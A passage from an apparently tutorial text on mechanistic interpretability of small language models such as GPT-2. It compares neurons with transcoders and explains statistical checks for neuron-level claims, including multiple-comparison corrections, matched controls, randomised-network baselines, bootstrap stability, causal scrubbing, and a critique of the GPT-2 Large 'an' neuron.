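Here y is the real output, ŷ the approximation and ȳ the average output. Replacement measures how much the model's predictions change when the stand-in replaces the MLP. The usual measure is KL divergence, which is zero if the two sets of next-token probabilities are identical.

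An approximation of a layer's output can have a lower squared error than another and still do more damage to the model's predictions. Suppose the output is (10, 1) and later layers use only the second number. Approximating it as (10, 0) gives a squared error of 1 but loses everything those layers use, while (5, 1) gives a squared error of 25 and leaves the predictions unchanged.

In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski first confirmed that neurons do badly on both measures if a researcher simply keeps the strongest ones and drops the rest. The FVU was above 1, so always guessing the average output would have been more accurate. They then trained a linear correction for each layer:

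ŷ = W y_k + b

where y_k is the output of the k strongest neurons. With this correction, the neurons changed the model's predictions less than transcoders did, although they still reconstructed the layers worse. The pattern held across the models they tested. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour.

This is good evidence against choosing a method by reconstruction error alone, but the comparison favours neurons because W was trained with a direct penalty on changes in the model's predictions, whereas a standard transcoder learns only to imitate its layer. Using neurons this way also requires training W, which for GPT-2 small would be as large as a tuned lens's matrix for the same layer and far smaller than a transcoder. Researchers need W only when they replace the MLPs with a few neurons, not when they ablate or patch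 neurons in the original model.

Compact graphs, with 10 to 100 units per token, still attributed more of the model's output to identifiable units, and less to error terms, when they were made with Google DeepMind's transcoders instead of neurons. The transcoders that keep a fixed number of features did not have this advantage over neurons.

### Evidence below 1 billion parameters

The evidence from models as small as GPT-2 is thin. The smallest model in Shabalin and Piotrowski's study has 1 billion parameters, and the smallest in Arora and colleagues' has 2 billion. Ye and colleagues also ran their automatic tests on GPT-2 and Pythia 70M, but did their manual inspection only on Gemma 2 2B. Features were clearly easier to interpret than neurons in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, which has far fewer than 1 billion parameters. None of these studies counts neuron features in a model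 the size of GPT-2 small.

The low share of neuron features in the 1B model's dictionary depends mostly on the width of the transcoder, so it is not a sign that neurons matter less in small models. If each of the 3,072 neurons in a layer of GPT-2 small had exactly one copy, neuron features would be 12.5% of a dictionary with 24,576 features but only 1.2% of one with 262,144.

GPT-2's architecture gives better reasons for caution. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLPs may have allowed newer models to represent more features without making their activations less sparse. GPT-2 doesn't have gated MLPs, so if they are right, its neurons may be more polysemantic than those in Gemma or Llama. GPT-2 small also has only 12 layers, and it is unclear how many of them would behave like the late layers of a larger model.

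With the public transcoders for GPT-2 small, it would be easy to check whether learned features match individual neurons. A researcher could compare each feature's encoder with every neuron's input weights, and its decoder with every neuron's output weights, after adjusting for LayerNorm's learned scale. This requires no training, and measuring how often the matching features are active needs only a sample of text.

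### When neurons are enough

Neurons are a sound choice for finding which parts of a late layer produce a behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski re-examined addition in Llama 3.1 8B, which earlier work had traced to 28 neurons in one layer. Zeroing these neurons lowered accuracy from 94% to 24%. In a public transcoder for that layer, 87 features wrote to the same part of the residual stream, and removing their contributions lowered accuracy to 31%. Of these, 63 closely matched one of the 28 neurons in output direction. The other 24 had no noticeable effect when removed on their own, so in this case the transcoder features were a longer list of units but not a better explanation.

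Neurons are also better for comparing checkpoints of one model during training, because a researcher can follow the same neuron across checkpoints without training a new dictionary for each one. The neuron's meaning may still change, so the researcher needs to recheck its label each time.

Neurons are not enough for finding a unit dedicated to a narrow concept. The clearest example is the bigram test, where transcoder features often specialised in a particular phrase but single neurons almost never did. Neurons are also a poor basis for labels that must cover the full range of activations, and for most claims about single concepts in early layers.

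For those questions, a transcoder is worth using if one already exists for the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders less than four times as wide as the MLP, which for GPT-2 small means fewer than 12,288 features. A feature that matches no neuron is best treated as a hypothesis about a group of neurons. The researcher can find the few neurons whose weights best reproduce the feature, as in the "red" example, and then ablate them together in the original model.

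## Testing a neuron-level claim

Suppose a researcher finds a neuron in GPT-2 small whose top-activating passages are full of plural nouns, and patching it raises the logit of "are" relative to "is". This isn't enough evidence to call it the plural neuron. The neuron may have ranked first by chance, or any disturbance of the same size might have the same effect. The result might hold only for these prompts, or a different explanation might fit equally well. Each possibility needs its own test, and most of the tests take little compute on a small model.

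### Luck in a large search

Searching every neuron in GPT-2 small means running 36,864 tests. At a significance threshold of 0.001, about 37 neurons will pass (36,864 × 0.001) even if none has a real effect.

Patching gives an exact answer for one pair of prompts, so chance variation comes from the choice of prompts. If a neuron's effect over 50 pairs averages 0.03 logits with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error is 0.05 / √50, or 0.007, and the average is 4.2 standard errors from zero. For a single neuron chosen in advance, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the true average is zero) would be about 0.0001. Among 36,864 neurons with no effect, three or four would reach a p-value this low by chance.

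The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests:

0.05 / 36,864 ≈ 0.0000014

With 50 prompt pairs, a neuron now has to be about 5.5 standard errors from zero to pass, and the neuron in the example falls short. This threshold keeps the chance of any false positive in the whole search to at most 5%.

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict, and limits the expected share of false positives among the neurons that pass. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k at which

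p(k) ≤ 0.05 × k / 36,864

All neurons up to that rank pass. If k is 100, the threshold is about 0.00014. About five neurons would meet it by luck, which is 5% of the 100 that pass. This method is the better choice for a shortlist, where a few mistakes do little harm.

Retesting on new prompts is a more convincing check. If the researcher retests the 37 neurons that passed by chance, using the same threshold of 0.001, the expected number that pass again is 0.037. Retesting also corrects the size of the effect, which the search exaggerates. With a standard error of 0.007, the highest-scoring of 36,864 neurons with no effect would score about 0.03 by chance, but around zero on new prompts.

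The number of tests should include everything the researcher tried. Searching for a neuron for each of ten behaviours and reporting the best one means 368,640 tests, and trying several measures or prompt templates increases the total. Fresh prompts also help, as long as the researcher fixes the neuron, the measure and the expected direction of the effect before running them.

A statistically significant effect can be small. Few neurons have an effect of exactly zero, so nearly all would pass a significance test with enough data. With the same standard deviation, an average effect of 0.001 logits would reach even the strict threshold after about 58,000 prompt pairs, since the threshold at that sample size is 4.8 standard errors.

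### Matched controls

Changing any neuron by a large amount disturbs the residual stream, which may alter the logit difference for reasons unrelated to plurality. Comparing the candidate with random neurons does not rule this out, because most neurons are nearly inactive on a given prompt and patching them changes almost nothing.

The controls should therefore be neurons in the same layer, patched at the same token position, whose patches cause a change of similar size. Suppose the candidate's activation changes by 3 between the prompts and its value vector has a length of 2, so the patch moves the residual stream by 6. The researcher picks 99 other neurons in that layer whose patches move the stream by between 5 and 7, and patches each one. If the candidate's effect is 0.225 and the largest control effect is 0.05, the candidate ranks first out of 100. If 30 of the controls have effects at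 least as large as the candidate's, the candidate's effect is probably just what a change of that size does in that layer.

If a layer doesn't have 99 suitable neurons, one alternative is to add random vectors of length 6 to the stream, though these may affect later layers less than a direction the model normally uses. For a claim about a set of neurons, each control should be a set with as many neurons from each layer as the original set.

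Matching the controls on direct logit attribution as well would be a mistake, because neurons that push equally hard towards "are" will have similar effects by construction. The comparison would then hide what the researcher wants to measure.

The researcher should also test the candidate neuron on an unrelated behaviour. A neuron that changes the logit difference between "are" and "is" by 0.2, and the difference between "he" and "she" by just as much, is not specific to grammatical number.

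### Untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of brain regions tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the name "dead salmon" to interpretability methods that find an explanation in a network known to have no relevant mechanism, such as one with random weights.

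An early example involved saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier. In 2018, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues found that some of these maps still looked plausible after they had randomised the network's weights. A map that mostly traces the outlines in a photograph will look sensible whatever the network has learned. Researchers have since found interpretable-looking sparse autoencoder features in transformers with random weights, so the problem extends beyond images and neurons.

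The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis again on many randomised copies of the network. If B is the number of copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. With 20 copies, it is about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

This test can also correct for a search over neurons. Suppose the best of GPT-2 small's 36,864 neurons detects plural nouns with an F1 of 0.60. The researcher also searches all 36,864 neurons in each of 100 random copies and records the best score from each. If the highest of these scores is 0.45, the p-value is 0.01. It needs no further correction because each copy's score came from the same search.

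*Dead Salmons* reports three experiments with probes, each using 100 randomised models:

- **Sentiment.** Probes on every layer of a trained BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing. None was statistically distinguishable from probes on the randomised models.
- **Parts of speech.** Only BERT's middle layers clearly beat the randomised models, and by much less than they beat a simple baseline.
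- **Locations.** A probe on the token embeddings of Pythia 160M already explained about 45% of the variation in places' coordinates. Random layers on top lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly.

These results are consistent with BERT encoding sentiment, because even a random network receives different vectors for "great" and "awful", and some of that difference survives its random layers. The test separates what the trained layers add from what was already in the input. For a neuron labelled "plural nouns", the equivalent test would check whether training produced the detector or whether a random mixture of word vectors would detect plural nouns equally well.

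#### Choosing the comparison

Comparison with a fully randomised model is a weak test of most causal claims. An untrained GPT-2 small has no preference for the right verb, so there is no behaviour to attribute to a neuron, and nearly any neuron in the trained model will look better. Stricter comparisons include resetting one block, using a partly trained checkpoint or shuffling the labels. To test whether single neurons detect the concept better than arbitrary directions in the same layer, a researcher can randomly rotate the neuron activations and search the rotated coordinates.

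#### The statistical proposal and objections to it

*Dead Salmons* goes further and proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured error. They would also report the remaining error, the uncertainty and the result of at least one comparison like those above. If several explanations fit equally well, they would report all of them.

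Many of the fixes for these failures so far, such as limiting a probe's capacity or adding random baselines, are statistical remedies, even if they aren't called that. This is the reply to the objection that the failures come from particular methods and that better methods will fix them. People who think a network implements one real algorithm, which researchers should try to find, still need evidence that distinguishes that algorithm from its rivals. Others would judge explanations by whether they are useful, but a usefulness score can also be high by chance.

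These replies are mostly convincing, but *Dead Salmons* acknowledges that the proposal still lets a researcher choose the questions and candidates so that a favourite explanation wins. Reporting those choices makes this easier to notice but doesn't prevent it. The proposal sensibly exempts exploratory work. A researcher doesn't need 100 random networks to get an idea from a neuron's top passages, but might need them to publish that idea as a finding.

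### New prompts, settings and seeds

A neuron's effect can be well above chance on average and still vary a lot. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this variation for connections between components in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, on the IOI task, subject-verb agreement and the task with years. When they calculated the exact effect of every connection on each IOI prompt in GPT-2 small, the effects varied widely between prompts of the same kind. Gradient approximations added noise.

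They then got very different circuits from the same model by varying the data and the method, including the choice of corrupted input, how they averaged, and the rule for removing weak connections. They conclude that a component's importance is a random variable, not a fixed property.

For neurons, the basic tool is the bootstrap:

1. From 300 prompt pairs, draw 300 at random, allowing repeats.
2. Rank the neurons on this new sample and keep the top 200.
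3. Repeat this 100 times.
4. For each neuron, report how often it made the list.

This needs no more runs of the model if the researcher has already saved every neuron's effect on every pair. Méloux and colleagues compare two lists with the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both lists. If two lists of 200 neurons share 150, their index is 150 / 250, or 0.6.

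Unimportant changes in the list can lower the index. If the neurons ranked 190th to 210th have almost the same effect, they will swap places in every sample. How often each neuron makes the list is more informative. A claim about a neuron that makes the list 99 times out of 100 is much safer than a claim about one that makes it 55 times.

A neuron's average effect can also be estimated precisely even when the effect varies widely between prompts. If the effect averages 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.60, the 95% confidence interval for the average over 300 pairs is about 0.23 to 0.37. But if the effects follow a normal distribution, the neuron would push the wrong way on nearly a third of prompts. Saying that it "makes the model choose the plural verb" would therefore be misleading, although it does favour the plural verb on average.

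There is some evidence that accounting for stability improves results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that filtering out components with unstable effects and combining several methods both worked particularly well in a circuit-finding competition.

The bootstrap only shows how the result would vary with more prompts of the same kind. If all 300 prompts have the form "The keys near the cabinet", it doesn't show whether the result holds for relative clauses. Testing those requires separate prompts, and other corrupted words and ablation replacement values also need separate tests.

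A general claim, such as "small transformers learn a neuron for plural subjects", needs to be tested on models from other training runs, though a claim about one neuron in the released GPT-2 small does not. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared the activations of every pair of neurons across five GPT-2 models with different random starting weights, over 100 million tokens. Only 1% to 5% of neurons had a close counterpart in the other models. At that rate, a model the size of GPT-2 small would have roughly 370 to 1,800 such neurons. The rest may still be useful in their own model, but a researcher shouldn't expect to find them in another one.

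### More than one explanation

Even a stable result can have several explanations. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data could in principle determine it uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual standards for a circuit are enough to identify a unique one.

One study trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to list every circuit in it, and 85 of them reproduced its behaviour perfectly. The study then labelled each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate that fitted its activations. On average, there were about 536 valid ways to label all the neurons in a circuit.

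They also started with two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched each step. A match counted only if it held perfectly when they swapped activations between inputs, as in activation patching. They found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm, so even a perfect score on a causal test didn't reveal which algorithm the network used.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons wide to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. This gives some hope that language models will have fewer explanations too, since they have to do many things with the same neurons.

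The counts are high partly because two circuits that differ by a single connection count as different explanations. A toy network with one task may also have much more redundancy per task than GPT-2. The authors accept that larger models could behave differently, but argue that someone would have to show why. They found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a bigger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

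#### Two sufficient pathways

*Dead Salmons* gives a simpler example, the OR case from activation patching, where A and B both copy an input X. If we zero B, the output still equals X, so A alone is a perfect circuit. B alone is also a perfect circuit, as are both together. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't tell us whether to choose A or B, because they are interchangeable.

We can tell the circuits apart with a further intervention, setting A to 1 when X is 0. The network then outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. The same test with B rules out the circuit containing only A. Only the circuit with both units gets every answer right. This worked because we knew where to intervene. In GPT-2 small, most of the difficulty is finding the right combination of interventions.

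A claim about the effect of one defined patch on one defined set of prompts is less exciting than a claim about where the model does something, but it is easier to defend. The effect has a single true value, which a researcher can measure. A claim about location, such as "this neuron is where the model computes whether the verb is singular or plural", is harder to defend because another neuron or group of neurons might pass the same tests.

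### Models with known mechanisms

Besides planting a pathway in an existing model, researchers can test their methods on a model whose whole mechanism they already know. Tracr produces such models by compiling a short program into the weights of a transformer. The tiny transformer in the discussion of ablation, which outputs the proportion of "x" characters, is one example. Most of the weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero, and no two concepts share a direction, so a method that works on one may fail on a trained model.

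For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built more realistic models by training transformers to follow known circuits. During training, they swapped activations between two inputs in both the known circuit and the transformer, and penalised the transformer if its output differed from the circuit's. They also swapped activations in components outside the circuit and penalised any change in the output, which discouraged the transformer from using those components. The collection has 86 models, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit.

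They used 16 of the Tracr-based models and the IOI model to compare methods for finding circuits. ACDC, a slow method that tests connections by removing them one at a time and keeps those that matter, did well. Attribution patching on connections did poorly, but adding integrated gradients made it competitive with ACDC. This agrees with earlier evidence that a gradient taken at one point can give a very inaccurate estimate of a component's effect.

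*InterpBench* has two limits for studying neurons. Its known circuits consist of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, so the right answer for a single neuron is unknown, and a researcher can only check whether the highest-ranked neurons are in the right blocks. Each model also does only one task, so it has too few features to show superposition.

#### The MIB benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on ordinary language models and on a model with a known IOI circuit. The correct circuit in an ordinary model is unknown, so *MIB* measured faithfulness for circuits of many sizes and averaged its distance from 1, which makes 0 the best possible score. The table shows some of the results, where a "node" is a component, as opposed to a connection between components.

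| Method | AUC on the known circuit (higher is better) | Distance for IOI in GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Real patching, connections | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching, connections | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| With integrated gradients on activations, connections | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, nodes | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| With integrated gradients, nodes | 0.62 | 0.27 |

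Real patching was nearly perfect on GPT-2 small but worse than random on the model with the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because real patching is slow. They also note that testing connections one at a time may not reliably predict the effect of removing many together. One known circuit is too little evidence to conclude that gradients are more accurate than the patching they approximate.

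Random scores are a useful control because some methods barely beat them. On grade-school science questions in Llama 3.1 8B, attribution patching on nodes scored 0.69, only slightly better than the 0.74 for random scores. Without the control, a reader might mistake 0.69 for modest success.

Node methods, which are closest to ranking neurons, score poorly partly because of how *MIB* measures circuit size. Including a node counts as including all of its outgoing connections, so a circuit reaches the size limit with few nodes. The summary score also weights all circuit sizes equally, so half of it comes from circuits with more than half of the model's connections. For a researcher who wants a list of 50 neurons, the faithfulness of small circuits is more useful than the summary score.

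Even so, integrated gradients improved the node scores on both tests in the table, which is a reason to prefer them to plain attribution patching for shortlisting neurons. *MIB* didn't include RelP.

*MIB* also tested ways of finding a concept inside a model's activations, and found sparse autoencoder features no better than "neurons", its term for any coordinate of a hidden vector. The experiments mostly used the residual stream, so they provide little evidence about neurons inside an MLP block.

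The choice of model limits what a researcher can test. GPT-2 small answered 92% of the IOI prompts correctly, but only 6% of the simple multiple-choice questions and none of the addition problems. Qwen 2.5 0.5B answered 99% of the IOI prompts and 100% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Researchers should measure accuracy first, because looking for the neurons behind an ability makes sense only if the model has that ability.

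### Causal scrubbing

The tests so far mostly concern one neuron or one list of neurons. Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a complete hypothesis about how a model produces a behaviour, including which components matter and which property of the input each one carries. If the hypothesis is right, replacing a component's activation with one from another prompt should not degrade the behaviour, as long as the two prompts agree on the property that component carries.

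For the running example, a simplified hypothesis could be that an early neuron at the subject detects whether the noun is plural, that one attention head carries this to the last position, and that no other component matters. The test then has four steps:

1. Replace the early neuron's activation with its activation on a random prompt whose subject has the same number. "The keys near the cabinet" might get the value from "The doctors behind the car".
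2. Do the same for what the head carries, choosing a new random prompt with the same number.
3. Replace every component that the hypothesis calls irrelevant with its activation on any random prompt, singular or plural.
4. Measure the logit difference in favour of the right verb, averaged over many prompts and many random choices.

The result is usually expressed as a share of the original behaviour. If the average is 1.5 in the normal model, 0 when every activation comes from a random prompt, and 1.2 after the replacements, the hypothesis preserves 80% of the behaviour. This resembles a faithfulness score but is stricter because the components inside the circuit also change.

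Scrubbing complements activation patching. Patching from "key" to "keys" shows that a difference in number matters, while scrubbing tests whether the supposedly irrelevant differences are in fact irrelevant. Scrubbing also uses activations from real prompts. Liu and Chen note that this is meant to keep the test close to the model's normal states, though the combination of activations can still be unnatural.

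A researcher with a claim about a single neuron can run a partial version of the test by replacing only that neuron's activation. This tests the neuron's label, but not whether the neuron is important.

#### How a false hypothesis can pass

Suppose the neuron's activation is 4 for plural household objects and 1 for every other noun, and that each unit of activation adds 0.075 to the logit difference. The hypothesis that the neuron represents grammatical number is therefore wrong. We test this hypothesis on plural prompts, half about household objects and half about people, by replacing the neuron's activation on each prompt with its activation on another random plural prompt.

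Half of the household prompts get a 1 instead of a 4, which lowers the result on each by 0.225 and the group average by 0.113. Half of the prompts about people get a 4 instead of a 1, which raises that group's average by 0.113. The average change over all the prompts is zero, so the hypothesis passes. Measuring the size of the change on each prompt, or reporting the two groups separately, would reveal the mistake.

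A vague hypothesis can also pass too easily. The hypothesis that a neuron depends on the entire prompt allows only the neuron's own activation as a replacement, so the behaviour can't change. A high score is strong evidence only if the hypothesis allows replacements that would have damaged the behaviour if it were false.

### The "an" neuron

A well-known example is the claim in *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* (Miller and Neo, 2023) that one neuron in GPT-2 Large is crucial for predicting "an". Miller and Neo were studying how GPT-2 predicts "an" instead of "a" when the choice depends on a word it hasn't generated yet.

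#### How they found it

"We Found An Neuron in GPT-2" switched from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 Large because it was surprisingly hard to find a prompt on which the smaller model predicts "an". After a similar sentence about a pear tree, followed by "I climbed up the apple tree and picked", GPT-2 Large gave "an" a probability of 64%. Changing "apple" to "lemon" made the model prefer "a".

The logit lens showed a large jump in favour of "an" after the MLP block of layer 31. Miller and Neo then inserted clean activations into the corrupted run. Restoring this whole MLP block recovered 49% of the clean prompt's logit difference. When they restored each of its neurons separately, neuron 892 alone recovered 50%. They conclude that the rest of the layer did not help, although other neurons might have had effects that cancelled out.

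They then tested the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The higher the neuron's activation, the more often "an" was the top prediction, until it always was. They also took the dot product of every neuron's output weights with the vector for "an". Neuron 892 had a far higher dot product than any other neuron, and "an" was the token it promoted most.

#### Which tests it passed

| Possible error | Evidence on neuron 892 |
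|---|---|
| Luck | The link with "an" held on 10 million tokens, but patching used one prompt pair |
| A generic effect | Comparison with every neuron in the layer, none matched for size |
| A result that needs no training | Not tested |
| Dependence on the prompt | Not tested by patching |
| Other neurons doing the same work | Not tested by ablation |
| A wrong account of what it carries | Not tested by causal scrubbing |

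The evidence for the claim is unlikely to be a coincidence. The neuron was chosen for its effect on a single prompt, but it also predicts "an" across 10 million tokens, and its output weights match "an" better than any other neuron's. These two findings are different kinds of evidence from the patching result, and all three support the claim.

In his feedback on Miller and Neo's hackathon entry, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda asked how many things they had tried. A commenter on the post later asked whether the choice between "a" and "an" might be p-hacking, meaning that they had tried many similar tasks and reported the one that worked. Miller and Neo replied to the commenter that it was the first thing they had investigated. Their answer is plausible, and a lucky choice of task would not easily explain the later checks. Luck in the size of the effect is harder to rule out, because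 the 50% comes from a single prompt, which they found by searching for one that strongly favored "an".

The comparison with other neurons is also fairly good. GPT-2 Large has 5,120 neurons per layer, so patching all of them in layer 31 gave 5,119 comparisons. Some of those neurons may have been nearly inactive, so controls with similar activation sizes would have been fairer. But a large activation alone is unlikely to explain why one neuron recovers half of the logit difference.

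An untrained network would probably add little here. It wouldn't choose correctly between "a" and "an", and its output weights would match the vector for "an" only by chance.

The main missing test is ablation. The hackathon abstract, *We Discovered An Neuron*, calls the neuron "largely responsible" for predicting "an", and the later post calls it crucial. Denoising shows that restoring the neuron was enough to recover half of the preference on one prompt, but not that the model needs the neuron. Miller and Neo point out that several other neurons also promote "an" fairly strongly and might produce the prediction on other prompts.

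The large dataset doesn't settle this either. It shows that high activation reliably goes with "an", which is precision. The post doesn't report recall, the share of all "an" predictions that occur when the neuron is highly active. The word occurred about 12,000 times, and the model made "an" its top prediction about 1,500 times. If the neuron had low activation for 1,000 of those 1,500 predictions, high activation could still be a reliable sign of "an", but the neuron wouldn't be responsible for most of the predictions.

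Miller and Neo acknowledge part of this in the comments, where they say the patching result only shows the neuron's importance on that particular prompt, which is why they looked at other evidence. They also say they haven't fully answered the original question. Neuron 892 turns information from earlier layers into a higher score for "an", but the post doesn't explain how the model anticipates a word that starts with a vowel. When they looked briefly at what feeds the neuron, no single layer stood out.

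The same search for tokens with one clearly dominant neuron also turned up a neuron for "though". Its activations were a much poorer guide to the model's predictions, partly because the neuron also promotes "however". When the match had to be exclusive in both directions, the top five pairs of neurons and tokens all showed strong correlations. But these are the five best of a very large number of possible pairs, so they don't show how often output weights alone identify a neuron's role.

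The missing ablation test would be easy to run. A researcher could take the 1,500 positions where the model predicted "an", set neuron 892 to its average activation, and count how often the top prediction changes. Repeating this with 99 matched neurons from layer 31 would bring the total to 150,000 runs if each position needs a separate run for each neuron, which is feasible on one graphics processor. If "an" remained the top prediction at most positions, "crucial" would be too strong a word, and the next step would be to ablate neuron 892 together with the other neurons that promote "an".
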